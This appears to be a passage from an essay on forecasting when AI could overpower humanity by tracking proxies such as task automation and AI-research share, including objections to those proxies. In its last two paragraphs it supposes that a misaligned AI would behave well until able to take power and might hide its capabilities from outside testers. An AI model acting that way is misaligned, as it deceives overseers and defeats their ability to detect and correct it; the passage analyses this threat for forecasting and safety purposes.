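Proxies also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose one person expects AI that could overpower humanity in 2029 and another expects it in 2035. Once both have named a variable and a threshold, they may find that they expect the same progress in AI, but one thinks 50% of tasks is enough and the other requires 10 billion AGIs. They can then argue about how a takeover would happen instead of how fast computing power will grow.

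Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans when AI crosses concrete thresholds, such as completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anyone planning for slow progress would have to reconsider at the second threshold. Anthropic claims that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, which is about halfway to that threshold, though "leads" and "substantially automates" may mean different things. Sarma and colleagues also recommend watching several imperfect signals together, because any one of them can mislead.

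The main objection is that the correlation between proxy and milestone could fail when it matters most, because what makes the situation dangerous can also keep the proxy low. A government close to a decisive advantage might hoard its best AI, and low GDP growth would then make the country seem further from that advantage than it is. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would have reason to behave well until it could take power, so a lack of visible power-seeking would be weak evidence that it didn't want power.

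Researchers can't rule this out with past data. They can check how task shares relate to investment or revenue, which all exist today, but they have no examples of AI overpowering humanity to calibrate a threshold against. Watching more signals helps only if they would fail for different reasons. Growth, adoption and revenue would all stay low if a developer kept its best AI to itself, so tracking all three is little better than tracking one. Outside testers could still detect that AI if the developer gave them access to its internal models and the AI didn't hide what it could do.
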